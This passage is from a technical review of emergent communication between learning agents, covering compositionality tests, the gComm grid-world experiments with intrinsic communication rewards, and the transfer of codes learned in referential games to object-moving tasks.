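A power law doesn't show that the sequences mean anything. Berman (2025), in *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models*, derives a power law for text typed at random. Suppose a program chooses among nine letters and a space with equal probability. There are 9ᵏ possible words of k letters, and each additional letter makes a particular word ten times less likely. Rank therefore grows roughly as 9ᵏ while frequency falls as 10⁻ᵏ, so frequency is roughly proportional to rank to the power −1.05, close to the −1 of human languages. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank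 Distribution*, found with three statistical tests that random texts don't match real ones closely. But Zhang and colleagues report only an approximately straight line, a much looser standard than those tests.

Their comparison with random strings is more informative, but it doesn't separate the order of the symbols from how often the speaker uses each one. If a speaker used one symbol half the time and ignored order, 25% of all pairs would be that symbol repeated, compared with 1% in random strings. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by also comparing each code with a shuffled version of itself. The study found no interesting grammatical structure in referential game messages of up to five symbols. Messages of up to ten symbols had significantly more structure than random ones, but much less than even simple human sentences.

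### Testing whether the sequences carry meaning

Zhang and colleagues also built new messages from the 20 most frequent sequences of each length. They sent these to the listener and counted how many blocks it placed before breaking the rules of the grammar. The table gives the average for each boundary.

| Training signal | Boundary | Random symbols | One frequent sequence, then random symbols | Only frequent sequences |
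|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 15 | 6.29 | 7.28 | 8.06 |
| Imitation | 25 | 6.34 | 6.70 | 6.04 |
| Immediate reward | 15 | 4.33 | 6.26 | 10.11 |
| Immediate reward | 25 | 5.47 | 6.58 | 7.24 |
| Delayed reward | 15 | 3.15 | 3.80 | 7.60 |
| Delayed reward | 25 | 2.75 | 4.27 | 7.14 |

With the boundary at 15, frequent sequences helped the immediate-reward listener most, adding 5.8 blocks compared with 4.5 for the delayed-reward listener. With the boundary at 25, they added only 1.8 blocks for the immediate-reward listener but still added 4.4 for the delayed-reward listener. The delayed-reward code differs mainly in that the effect persists when training includes larger structures.

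This test shows that the listener responds to frequent sequences, but it doesn't show what those sequences mean. There is no target, so the listener gets credit for any structure the grammar allows. The listener has also learned the rules of stacking. In the ordinary tests, at least 80% of the agents' first mistakes still followed the grammar, compared with 20% for random actions. Messages made of frequent sequences are also more like those the listener received in training, which could explain part of the improvement. The researchers caution that the result doesn't show that a sequence means the same thing in every position or context.

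They also removed symbols from the beginning or end of messages. The delayed-reward listener coped best when the beginning was missing, and both reward-trained listeners coped better than the imitation listener when the end was missing. This could be because parts of a message have their own meanings, or because the speaker uses its 15 symbols to repeat information that needs only six. Removing the first symbol made the delayed-reward pair with a boundary of 25 complete significantly fewer structures, so some information was not repeated. These results come from the best pair for each signal, so they may partly reflect differences between individual pairs.

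Similar structures tended to get similar messages in all three codes. The researchers measured the distance between two structures as the number of edits needed to turn one list of placements into the other. A list of 5 placements is at least 20 edits away from a list of 25, so messages that indicated only the number of blocks could produce some of this pattern.

### How far the evidence supports compositionality

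The delayed-reward code reuses sequences more than the others do, and its listener copes better with new combinations of them and with missing symbols. A partly compositional code would produce these results, but none of the tests connects a particular sequence to a particular block, stack or position, so the evidence is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues suspect that delayed reward leads to a more robust code because the learning problem is harder, but they did not test this. Despite this robustness, pairs trained with delayed reward generalized somewhat worse overall to new sizes.

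In human languages, the sounds alone often show where words end, because the next sound is harder to predict after the end of a word than in the middle of one. *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme* (Ueda, Ishii and Miyao, 2023) used this principle to divide codes from signalling games into segments. The codes met some of the statistical conditions for the method to work, but the segments did not seem to be meaningful.

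However, longer units can carry meaning. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* reports a reconstruction game in which some attributes had more values than the speaker had symbols, so single symbols could not name every value. On average, units of several symbols were more specific to one attribute than single symbols were. But the agents had to convey a list of attributes, whereas a picture of blocks isn't already divided into parts.

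The method in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* could test Zhang and colleagues' codes more directly. It compares messages with lists of what they describe, finds the sequence and meaning that are most informative about each other, removes that pair from the data, and repeats the search. Across the five codes in that study, topographic similarity had no obvious relationship to how many basic meanings each unit combined, so similar messages for similar structures are a poor guide to whether a code has separate parts. If the possible meanings were the blocks or stacks of each target, the method could suggest which sequence stands for which stack. A researcher could then replace that sequence in a message and check whether the listener changed only that stack.

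## Pushing and pulling objects: the gComm experiments

Unlike a picture of stacked blocks, an instruction such as "pull the red circle twice" comes divided into an action, a colour, a shape and a number, each of which a symbol can name. If the agents have a symbol for each part, the listener may be able to carry out a new combination the first time it comes up. Hazra, Dixit and Sen (2020), in *Infinite use of finite means*, tested this by leaving some combinations out of training. They also gave the agents small extra rewards for communicating well.

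The gComm grid world is based on grounded SCAN, a data set of labelled examples from which a network learns to turn written instructions into actions. In gComm only the speaker receives the instruction, and the listener learns what to do from reward.

### One episode of "pull the red circle twice"

1. A parser turns the instruction into a list of 18 bits. They give the target's size (four bits), shape (four), colour (four) and weight (two), and the task (four). If the circle has size 2, the list is 0100 0010 1000 01 0010. "Twice" has no bit of its own, because an object that needs two pulls is simply a heavy object.
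2. The speaker sends four symbols, each with four possible values. Each symbol is a one-hot list, which means that one of its four bits is 1 and the others are 0. The speaker sends nothing more after that.
3. The listener sees a grid of 4 by 4 cells. For each cell it gets 17 bits, which give the size, shape and colour of any object there, and show whether the listener is in the cell and which way it is facing. The grid doesn't show weight. Two distractors share the target's colour or shape, such as a red square and a blue circle.
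4. The listener compares the message with every cell and gives each cell an attention weight, which is high if the cell seems to hold the target.
5. A master policy reads the message and chooses between two sub-policies, one for pushing and one for pulling. Both can also move in four directions. For a walking task, the program picks one of the two at random.
6. The pulling sub-policy walks onto the circle's cell and pulls. Nothing happens, because the circle is heavy. It pulls again, the circle moves back and the agents earn a reward of 1.

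In the fourth step, the network turns the message into a list of numbers, z, and each cell's bits into a list of the same length, gᵢ. The score of cell i is the dot product z · gᵢ, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The network then scales the 16 scores to get the attention weights. Suppose the symbol for red adds 2 to the score of any red object, and the symbol for circle adds 2 to that of any circle. The red circle then scores 4, each distractor scores 2, and the other 13 cells score 0. With the usual softmax scaling, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score, the red circle gets 66% of the attention and each distractor gets 9%.

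This design suits a compositional code. The message enters through a linear layer, so each symbol adds the same numbers to z whatever the other symbols are. If "red" and "square" each have a symbol, a red square gets a high score even if it has never been the target. With many holistic codes, the same listener would do poorly at finding even familiar objects. Some of the generalization in these experiments may therefore come from the listener's network rather than from the way the code developed.

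The agents learn by REINFORCE, and the straight-through estimator carries gradients back to the speaker. The program chooses which task the agents practise by measuring how far each task's latest reward is from its running average, and picks tasks in proportion to this difference. If the differences are 0.1 for walking, 0.2 for pushing and 0.2 for pulling, the agents practise walking 20% of the time and the other two 40% each. They therefore spend less time on tasks where their performance has stopped changing.

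### Learned messages compared with fixed and perfect ones

Hazra and Dixit measured how much agents gain from learned messages without the extra rewards. The speaker sent three symbols, and all objects were light. The grid held a target and four distractors in the walking task, but only two distractors in the task where the listener had to push or pull the target.

| Condition | Reward for walking | Reward for pushing or pulling |
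|---|---|---|
| Random speaker | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Fixed speaker | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Learned messages | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Perfect speaker | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Oracle listener | 0.99 | 0.90 |

For walking, learned messages close 52% of the gap between the fixed and perfect speakers [(0.70 − 0.43) / (0.95 − 0.43)]. For pushing and pulling, they close 57% [(0.55 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15)]. The difference between the two tasks is too small to be meaningful, because each reward comes from only 100 test episodes, and a success rate of 0.70 over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.05.

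The fixed speaker's scores also show how well the listener does without information. With five objects, the listener succeeded 43% of the time, whereas walking to one at random would succeed 20% of the time. It probably did better because ten steps on a small grid were enough to visit several objects. When it also had to choose between pushing and pulling, its scores in the table were 15% and 19%, close to the 17% expected from a single guess among three objects and two actions. Uninformed search evidently helps much less when the listener has to do something to the object it finds.

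In the pushing and pulling task, pairs using a learned code fell 0.45 short of a perfect score, mostly because of the code. When the target's cell was marked for the listener, the shortfall was still 0.10, which must come largely from carrying out the task. Finding the target from a perfect description added 0.05, and using a learned code instead added the remaining 0.30.

Learning a code also took longer. The learned pairs needed about five times as many episodes as the oracle listener to reach their final performance, and about twice as many as the listener with a perfect speaker. The listener's performance leveled off sooner with the fixed speaker than with the random one, presumably because a message that never changes is easier to ignore.

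### Two rewards for communicating

Hazra and colleagues wanted a small channel because agents can easily settle on a holistic code when the channel has spare capacity. In their walking task, the speaker sent two symbols with four values each, giving 16 possible messages, exactly enough for each combination of four colours and four shapes. But they found that agents with a small channel had more trouble agreeing on a code as the number of instructions grew.

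Hazra and colleagues describe two ways in which communication fails. In undercoverage, the speaker uses the same message for different instructions, so the listener learns a fixed sequence of moves that sometimes succeeds. In speaker abandoning, the listener stops using the messages. In both cases the speaker gets little useful feedback. To address each problem, they added an intrinsic reward that depends on how the agents use messages rather than on whether they complete the task.

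**The reward for informative messages.** The first reward is based on the mutual information between the instruction's concepts c and the message m:

I(c; m) = H(c) − H(c | m) = H(c) + E[ log p(c | m) ]

H(c) measures the uncertainty about the instruction before anyone sees the message, and H(c | m) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The speaker can't change H(c), because the program chooses the instructions. The speaker can only lower H(c | m), by making the instruction easier to work out from the message.

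The true probabilities p(c | m) are unknown and change as the code changes. The researchers therefore train another network, the discriminator, to guess the instruction from the message. Its guesses are probabilities q(c | m), and they satisfy

E[ log p(c | m) ] − E[ log q(c | m) ] = E[ D(p ‖ q) ] ≥ 0

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that is never negative. It follows that

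I(c; m) ≥ H(c) + E[ log q(c | m) ]

By increasing the right-hand side, the speaker raises the guaranteed minimum of the mutual information. The discriminator's average error is L = −E[log q(c | m)], so in practice the agents receive a bonus of 0.01 × (2.80 − L) at the end of each episode. The constant 2.80 is close to H(c) for 16 equally likely objects, which is ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

The bonus is therefore about zero if the discriminator can only guess and 0.028 if it is always right, compared with 1 for completing the task. If a blue circle and a yellow circle have the same name, the discriminator can do no better than a 50–50 guess between them. Its error in those episodes is at least ln 2 = 0.69, which reduces the agents' bonus by 0.007. The bonus is small, but the agents receive it whether or not the listener completes the task.

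This reward favours distinct messages but doesn't directly favour compositional ones, because a holistic code with a separate name for every object also has the highest possible mutual information. The discriminator may add pressure towards compositionality, since it has to learn the code from small samples of past messages. A compositional code should be easier to learn, as in Li and Bowling's experiments with new listeners, so it would reduce the discriminator's error sooner.

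The second reward uses the causal influence of communication as a training goal rather than only as a measurement. At each step, the agents earn a bonus based on how much the message influences the listener's next action.

The speaker can't see the grid, so p(m) doesn't depend on it, and p(a, m | grid) = p(m) π(a | m, grid), where π is the listener's policy. The factor p(m) then cancels inside the logarithm of the formula for causal influence, which leaves

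I(a; m | grid) = Σ p(m) π(a | m, grid) log [ π(a | m, grid) / p(a | grid) ]

This is the average divergence between what the listener does after a particular message and what it does on average over all messages. To estimate the listener's average behavior, the program samples ten alternative messages at each step and computes how the listener would respond to each. It then multiplies the divergence by 0.01 and adds it to the reward.

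In the earlier example of a listener at a fork, the influence of 0.53 bits (0.37 in natural-log units) would earn a bonus of 0.0037. But the listener would earn the same bonus if it always turned the wrong way. The bonus can only keep the listener paying attention to the messages, so the listener has to learn the right response from the reward for completing the task.

### How the code changed

In the walking task, pairs with both intrinsic rewards earned about as much as a listener with a perfect speaker, and their codes had a topographic similarity of about 0.9, higher than that of pairs without the rewards. Both kinds of pairs had the same small channel, so a small channel alone wasn't enough to produce such orderly codes. The comparison doesn't show how much each reward contributed.

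Hazra and colleagues also removed the reward for completing the task. Topographic similarity still reached about 0.6, but the listener performed much worse. They explain that the intrinsic rewards encourage an orderly code but don't teach the listener to explore the grid. Much of the order in the code can therefore develop without a reward for walking to the right object.

They published part of one code, which shows what the symbols stood for:

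| Colour | Circle | Square | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | aB | bB | cB |
| Blue | aD | bD | cC |
| Yellow | aD | bC | cD |
| Green | aA | bA | cA |

The first letter always gives the shape. The second usually gives the colour, with B for red, D for blue, C for yellow and A for green. The red square never appeared as a target in training, but its name, bB, correctly combines the letters for square and red. All the mistakes are in the names of objects that the agents had practised with. The blue and yellow circles have the same name, and the colour letters of the blue and yellow cylinders are swapped.

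These 12 names have a topographic similarity of 0.74. Changing three letters would raise the score to 1, so a few errors affect the score a lot when there are so few objects. As in Li and Bowling's game, the agents lose little reward when objects share a name.

### A new object and a new action

The researchers tested zero-shot generalization in two ways. In the first test, the target was a red square. Red squares had appeared only as distractors during training, so the listener had learned "red" from targets of other shapes and "square" from targets of other colours. It had also never received a reward for going to a red square, which may have made the test harder.

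In the second test, the listener had to pull a heavy object. It had practised pushing both light and heavy objects but pulling only light ones.

| Instruction | Without intrinsic rewards | With intrinsic rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a red square | 73.43% | 80.24% |
| Push a red square | 67.17% | 72.45% |
| Pull a red square | 66.80% | 73.29% |
| Pull a red square twice | 65.25% | 69.77% |

Intrinsic rewards raised success on all four instructions, by 4.5 to 6.8 percentage points, but the table doesn't show how much the results varied between training runs. Pairs without intrinsic rewards also generalized fairly well, so most of the ability to handle new combinations must come from something else, such as the structure of the input or the listener's network.

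These figures are also hard to compare with the earlier ones. Agents without intrinsic rewards did better here at pushing and pulling an unfamiliar red square than Hazra and Dixit's agents did on their own task, where they scored 0.55 with learned messages. One likely reason is that Hazra and Dixit's listener used a single policy to choose among all six actions, whereas the listener here had separate sub-policies for pushing and pulling. Hazra and colleagues found that separate sub-policies helped greatly when agents trained on all three tasks.

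The last test is meant to show that the listener understands the symbol for "heavy" and knows that it calls for two pulls, but it is weaker evidence of this than it seems. The listener's policy, as the researchers describe it, depends only on the current grid and the message. When a heavy object doesn't move after the first pull, the grid is unchanged, so the listener is just as likely to pull again. If the episode ends as soon as the object moves, the listener can succeed without knowing the weight. A stricter test would count a second pull on a light object as a failure, or replace the symbol for "heavy" with the one for "light" and check whether the listener stops after one pull.

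Across the codes that Hazra and colleagues examined, topographic similarity correlated at 0.75 with success on the red square. Chaabouni and colleagues had found almost no such relationship in their reconstruction game. The two results may be compatible. Chaabouni and colleagues compared codes within the same combination of object set and channel size, and their listener only had to name attributes. In gComm, better-trained pairs may have both a more orderly code and a listener that walks better, which would produce a correlation even if the code's structure did not help. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* reports a weaker correlation of 0.43, over 80 training runs, between positional disentanglement and accuracy on new combinations. Accuracy was 79.3% in runs with compositional codes and 75.9% in the others.

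Hazra and colleagues also looked at the attention weights in episodes where the listener failed. In most, the listener gave the correct cell the highest weight but didn't reach it. In one example, it kept stepping forward and back until time ran out. A listener without memory, like Kajić and colleagues', can easily get stuck in a loop.

In a referential game, these episodes would have counted as successes, because the listener had already picked out the right object. The zero-shot figures in gComm therefore understate how often the listener understood the message. The researchers don't report how many such failures occurred, so the size of the understatement is unknown.

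### How different is this from a referential game?

Hazra and colleagues argue that referential games restrict the use of language because the listener doesn't move, nothing in the world changes, and the inputs are usually simple objects with few attributes. The first two points are fair. In gComm, the listener has to reach an object and move it, and the instruction includes a task as well as a target.

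The third applies to gComm too. Its speaker gets a short list of already separated attributes, as in the simplest referential games. The list has 18 bits, compared with 12 in Li and Bowling's game, but in the walking task the code only has to distinguish 16 combinations of colour and shape, half as many as Li and Bowling's 32 objects. Other referential games had already used photographs instead.

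The channel also fits the instruction closely. Hazra and Dixit chose three symbols so that the task, the shape and the colour could have one each. Each symbol has four possible values, matching the four colours and four shapes. The agents still have to discover this arrangement, and Kottur and colleagues showed that a suitable vocabulary doesn't guarantee a compositional code. But the problem would be much harder if the agents also had to find out how many parts a message needs.

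The test of new objects is also narrow, because it holds out only one of the 16 combinations of colour and shape, the red square. The agents still see red with the three other shapes and square with the three other colours. Kottur and colleagues held out 20% of their objects, and Chaabouni and colleagues held out 10% of much larger sets. Another combination might have been easier or harder than the red square, particularly since the published code mixes up blue and yellow.

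The speaker can't see the grid, so its messages in the walking task can do little more than name the target, much as in a referential game. The task differs in that the distractors share the target's colour or shape, so messages that encode only colour often leave the listener guessing. But a referential game could use the same distractors.

Symbols for actions would be a clearer contribution, because most referential games have no actions for a verb to describe, but the published code has symbols only for shapes and colours. The evidence that agents also had a reusable symbol for pulling comes from the listener's behaviour. The master policy makes such a symbol easier to develop because it reduces each verb to a choice between two ready-made sub-policies.

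### Codes for handling objects since 2025

Verbs are still little studied. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, note that research on communication between robots has mostly covered names for objects. Their simulated robot learns to obey sentences such as "push red cube" rather than developing a code, so the experiment corresponds to the listener's half of gComm with a perfect speaker.

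The robot has two wheels, an arm and a small camera. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 sentences, of which it practised 60. It later carried out the other 120 with 85.1% success. When the researchers cut the vocabulary so that it made only 48 sentences, and again trained the robot on a third of them, success on the rest fell to 29%. If differences in weight are ignored, gComm's three tasks, four colours and four shapes also make 48 instructions, but its agents practised 45 of them. Its zero-shot scores may therefore depend heavily on how few combinations were left out of training.

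Tinker and colleagues also use intrinsic rewards, but theirs are larger for actions with surprising results, which encourages the robot to explore. Without this curiosity reward, the robot's success on new sentences was 41% after 60,000 rounds of training and 80.8% after 120,000, so the reward mainly made learning faster. A similar reward might help in gComm when the listener finds the target but can't reach it, since the rewards for communicating don't teach the listener to move.

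In gComm the speaker is told whether an object is heavy, whereas a robot would have to find out for itself. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* studies this harder problem using videos of two identical-looking balls that collide. The balls' relative mass can't be seen in any single picture, so the speakers have to infer it from how the balls move. With four speakers, each of which saw part of the video, the listener compared mass and bounciness correctly 87.4% of the time for new combinations. That result used a vision network trained on video; with one trained on still pictures, accuracy was 77.7%. In real videos of objects new to the agents, comparisons of mass were correct 85.6% of the time.

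The listener in that study only compares two objects and never handles them. Information that is enough for comparing objects may not be enough for handling them. In a related test with a ball on a ramp, a new network had to identify how bouncy the ball was from a single message. It was right 23% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance, because the code described which of two balls was bouncier rather than how bouncy each one was. A listener that has to decide whether to pull an object once or twice needs information about the object itself.

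Robot arms can also use a message to choose correctly but fail to carry out the task. In *CoLA* (2026), one arm has to place a box on the correct tray without seeing the box's colour, which another arm can communicate through a learned channel. In one version, arms without messages always placed the box but chose the correct tray only 34.7% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. Arms with messages placed the box in just 52.0% of episodes, but when they did, they chose the correct tray 71.8% of the time. Their overall success rate was therefore 37.3%, so close to the 34.7% without messages that it doesn't show how much the messages improved the choice of tray.

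Average results can also hide differences between training runs. When Chauhan and Bera trained two simulated arms to lift and carry a bar, their 25 runs with learned messages fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The arms started with the bar in their grip, so the failures did not come from having to learn to grasp it. A different way of training the messages raised average success to 69%, still well below the result with a hand-written speaker. gComm's training curves average only five runs, too few to show such a split reliably.

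Other recent robot systems do not have to develop a code. *CoDDP* (Sun and Firoozi, 2026) specifies what information two robot arms exchange, including each arm's position, whether its gripper is closed and its predicted path. The arms learn from demonstrations how to use this information. In *CoLF* (2026), two four-legged robots push an object to a landmark named in an ordinary written instruction. In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (Pandit, Shrestha and Fern, 2025), teams of two to ten robots lift and carry an object together without exchanging messages, coordinating through the forces they exert on it.

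An emergent code can also help train a robot that works alone. *EC^2* (2023) used one to pre-train a language model on recorded robot behaviour. The model then helped new policies learn tasks, such as operating a simulated kitchen, from fewer examples. The code described what happens in a task, and no second robot had to act on it.

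## Carrying a code from a referential game into an object-moving task

In the acting tasks described so far, speakers and listeners developed their codes within the task. They could instead develop a code in a referential game, where feedback comes after a single choice, and then use it in the acting task. Feng, An and Lu (2023), in *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, trained a speaker to describe pictures of two objects, then gave its messages to a new listener that had to move two objects into the same arrangement. They chose spatial relations because naming a single object usually isn't enough for a task with several steps.

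### A game about two objects

Each picture shows two white shapes, each of one of five kinds, on a black background. The first can be to the right of the second, directly above it, above and to the right, or above and to the left. The other four directions would only repeat these, since a circle to the left of a square is also a square to the right of a circle. This makes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations. The researchers trained the agents on 80 of them and held back 20 for testing.

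The speaker sends six symbols from a vocabulary of five, which allows 15,625 messages. The listener chooses among 32 pictures in training and 20 in testing, so random guessing is right 5% of the time in the test. The speaker learns by REINFORCE from the right-or-wrong reward. The listener is shown the target picture after choosing and learns from it as a labelled example.

### Why the agents need different pictures

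A spatial relation can look very different from one picture to the next. Feng and colleagues wrote a program that draws each combination with random sizes, rotations and positions, and compared three ways of using it:

- Fixed pictures: there is one picture for each combination, and both agents always see it.
- Shared pictures: the program draws new pictures each time, but both agents see the same picture of the target.
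- Separate pictures: the program draws one picture of the target for the speaker and another for the listener.

If both agents see the same picture, they can succeed without describing the relation between the shapes. The speaker might indicate that one shape is near the bottom edge, and the listener could find the picture that matches. If the agents see separate pictures, that shape may be somewhere else in the listener's version, so only the shapes and their relation are sure to match. Lazaridou and colleagues had shown their agents different photographs for the same reason, and *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning* (2020) describes a game that alters the target picture.

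Agents trained with shared pictures did well on the held-out combinations as long as they still saw the same picture. When tested with separate pictures, agents trained in either of the first two ways failed to generalize. Agents trained with separate pictures were right close to 80% of the time.

That figure doesn't show that the agents had a complete code. Suppose the 20 candidates were the 20 held-out combinations, which the researchers had picked at random. Agents using a code that named only the two shapes would win about 57% of rounds on average. They would win about 75% if the code also indicated which shape was higher (or farther right, if they were level), but not the exact direction.

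A second test gives better evidence. The researchers froze the speaker and trained a new network to identify the 20 held-out combinations from the speaker's messages. They also tried to identify the combinations from the output of the speaker's image network, to find out how much information about them the speaker had.

| Training pictures | Correct from the speaker's image network | Correct from its messages |
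|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 84.4% | 32.8% |
| Shared | 76.2% | 31.8% |
| Separate | 100.0% | 90.8% |

By the same calculation as before, messages that left out the exact direction would allow only about 75% accuracy, so the speaker trained with separate pictures must usually have distinguished the relations. But the new network had labelled examples of all 20 combinations, so the result shows only that the speaker gave unfamiliar combinations distinct messages, not that a listener could interpret such a message on first receiving it. The original listener had to do that, which may be why it was right less often.

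The first two speakers' image networks captured most of the information about shapes and relations, but their messages left it out because the game didn't require it. Shared pictures also worked no better than fixed ones, so more variety didn't help unless the two agents saw different versions.

Pretraining the image network can remove this benefit. Feng and colleagues gave both agents a network pretrained with SimCLR, a method that teaches it to produce similar numbers for different pictures of the same combination. The agents did well on familiar combinations but poorly on new ones. The researchers suggest that the two pictures of the target looked almost identical to the agents, as if they were sharing one picture again. But pretraining doesn't always hurt. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, speakers with a frozen image network reached 78.0% on new combinations,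 compared with 67.8% when the network could change during training.

The published version of Feng, An and Lu (2024) includes six messages for held-out combinations. Three use only the symbols 4 and 0 (444040, 444440 and 000040), and the other three begin with 20 (203113, 203133 and 200311). The researchers see clear patterns for different relations in these messages, but six examples are too few to show whether each relation has its own symbol. They acknowledge that a program for drawing random pictures may not be available in other settings, and suggest using different views of the same scene instead. Two robots standing in different places would already have such views.

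### Moving the objects into place

The acting task, Object Placement, uses a grid of 3 by 3 cells.

1. The program puts two objects on the grid and shows the speaker a picture of the relation they should have.
2. The speaker describes the picture in six symbols. The listener sees a message at every step, along with the position and shape of each object.
3. The listener picks a cell and one of four directions. If the cell contains an object and the next cell in that direction is free, the object moves there.
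4. When the objects have the right relation, the episode ends with a reward of 1. Every other step costs 0.01, and the episode times out after 20 steps.

The speaker is the one trained with separate pictures, and its weights are frozen. The listener is new, so it has to learn from reward both what the messages mean and how to move the objects. It is trained with proximal policy optimization, the policy-gradient method from the BabyAI experiments. Feng and colleagues compared it with listeners given other information about the goal, and trained each kind five times.

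| What the listener received | Result |
|---|---|
| The true relation | Learned fastest |
| Messages from the referential-game speaker | Same final performance, learned almost as fast |
| Output of an image network trained on labelled pictures | Same final performance, learned more slowly |
| Output of a SimCLR image network | Same final performance, learned more slowly |
| The picture itself | Did not learn the task |
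| Messages from a speaker trained in this task | Worse final performance |

The code therefore carried over to a task with several steps, and a new listener could learn it from reward alone. It was also easier to learn from than the output of the image networks. Feng and colleagues think this supports the view that discrete symbols help agents learn from less data.

But the message only needs to convey which of eight directions should separate the two shapes, because the listener can already see which shapes are on the grid. The listener could also manage without a message, by putting one object in the centre and moving the other around it. The outer object then passes through all eight directions, so the listener needs at most nine moves and earns at least 0.92. A perfect message can add no more than 0.08 to that, although it can shorten the episode considerably.

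The listener that saw the picture directly could also have used this search, but it never learned to complete the task. Difficulty recognizing a relation in a picture therefore can't fully explain its failure. The set of available actions probably contributed, because seven of the nine cells are always empty. At least 28 of the 36 possible actions therefore do nothing, and an untrained listener wastes most of its moves.

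A second version of the task supports this explanation. In this version, two listeners receive the same message, and each controls one object and chooses only a direction. Listeners that saw the picture itself performed well, as did all the others except those with a speaker trained in the task. Listeners that received the transferred messages learned fastest, even faster than those that received the true relation.

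### Is a referential game the better place to learn a code?

Feng and colleagues conclude that a referential game may be a better place to start learning a code than the acting task, because it gives the speaker more effective feedback. This fits Bogin and colleagues' finding that policy gradient failed on their hardest missions. But the conditions Feng and colleagues compared differ in several ways at once.

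Both speakers learned by REINFORCE, but from different rewards. In the referential game, the reward depended on a single choice by a listener that was learning from labelled examples. In Object Placement, it depended on the listener's actions over a whole episode, and that listener was also learning from reward. The two agents also took turns training, for 1,000 steps each. The experiment therefore shows that this way of training a speaker in the task works poorly. A better method might work much better, as the context-consistent obverter did for Bogin and colleagues.

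The amount of training differed too. The transferred speaker had already trained for up to 30,000 epochs before the learning curves for Object Placement begin. Those curves cover about 250 epochs, although the two kinds of epoch may not be the same length. The other speaker had to learn both to interpret pictures and to describe them during Object Placement itself.

Another result suggests that inexperience with pictures wasn't the whole problem. The researchers continued training the successful speaker from the referential game in Object Placement, with a new listener. This speaker already had a good image network and a good code, but the pair did only about as well as a pair trained from scratch. The researchers think exploration during the new training probably destroyed the code. Training did little to preserve it while the new listener couldn't yet interpret the messages.

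Codes don't always break down in this way. *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026) describes a speaker trained to communicate with a listener that saw images. When the speaker was paired with a new listener that received sound, accuracy fell to chance, but it rose substantially after more than two epochs of further training. After about 15 epochs, the speaker communicated well with both listeners. The task didn't involve moving objects, however, so the speaker didn't have to learn from the outcome of a long series of moves.

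In Chauhan and Bera's robot-arm task, which did involve such a series, starting with a trained listener improved the result in 16 of 25 runs and made it worse in two. Those runs also inherited both arms' movement skills and received twice as much training in total, so the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. For Object Placement, a useful test would be to keep the speaker frozen until the new listener has learned its code, and then let the speaker change.

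The target pictures in Object Placement came from the 80 combinations that the speaker had practised with. The experiment shows that a familiar description is useful in a new task, but not that the listener could act on an unfamiliar description. The researchers also used only the speaker trained with separate pictures. Since the listener sees the shapes, one of the other speakers might have worked well enough, even though its messages contained much less information. Feng and colleagues describe the task as somewhat simple and call for tests in more general tasks.

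*From Grunts to Lexicons* argues that in realistic settings agents learn what to say as they learn how to act, which is a more basic objection to developing a code elsewhere. Speakers in BabyAI developed messages for "turn right" and for searching along the walls. A game with still pictures gives a speaker reason to describe objects and relations, but no reason to develop messages like these. Object Placement suits a transferred code because its goal is the kind of thing the speaker described in the game.

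### Other ways to reuse a code

A referential game with videos can produce symbols for actions. In *EC^2*, the listener had to pick out a video of a robot arm, and some distractors were the same video played backwards or out of order, so the agents had to pay attention to movement. The paper prints the messages for six videos. Symbol 538 appears in the messages for all three videos of the arm reaching for something and in none of the others, though six messages are very little evidence. Including the code when pre-training the language model raised a robot's later success at following written instructions by 3.4 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the tasks and the number of demonstrations.

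Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *ETHER*, use a referential game to help a single agent learn from its failures at picking up a particular object in BabyAI. An established method, hindsight experience replay, relabels failed episodes. If the agent was supposed to fetch a blue ball but picked up a green key, the method stores the episode as a success at fetching a green key. Relabeling normally requires a ready-made program to describe what the agent achieved. In ETHER, a speaker and a listener play a referential game with the agent's observations, and each sees a differently altered version of the image. The speaker then supplies the new description, and the listener judges which observations fit it.

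The agent succeeded 67.7% of the time with this help, 58.0% without it and 74.4% with perfect relabelling. The standard errors are 4 to 7 points, so the improvement is uncertain. The instructions were in English, and the researchers used an additional training objective to bring the code closer to English words, but this worked only partly. The speaker correctly mentioned the colour of a visible object about 25% of the time, and never got both the colour and the shape of an object right. If the improvement is real, even a very rough description can help an agent learn to act.

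Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly transferred codes to tasks without a moving listener. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* looks for codes that help a language model learn human languages. It pre-trains the model on 15 million symbols of an emergent code, then measures how well the model learns a human language from 2 million. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* reports that new listeners could use a frozen code to answer a new question, whether one ball's elasticity was greater than another ball's friction. They were right 93.8% of the time, compared with 92.2% for agents that developed a code for this question from scratch. The existing code gave only a small advantage, perhaps because agents can easily develop a new one when the listener only has to answer.

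A code can transfer to a new task even when the agents that use it can't do that task. *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (Marincat, 2026) describes an experiment with groups of language models that exchange lists of numbers instead of discrete symbols. Their code for intermediate results worked perfectly with a new family of instructions, but the groups as a whole failed to carry out those instructions without further training.

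Agents can also keep their acting skills and change the code. *Learning Translations* (Cope and McBurney, 2024) studies how a newcomer can join agents that already share a code. In one of its tasks, two agents move on a 5 by 5 grid, and each has information about the other's goal but can't see its own. The newcomer first practises the task with other new agents and develops a separate code with them. It then learns from recordings of the established agents to translate between the two codes. With few recordings, this worked much better than imitating the established agents, because the newcomer already knew how to do the task and only had to learn the code.

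## Moving listeners outside grids: a continuous plane and 3D houses

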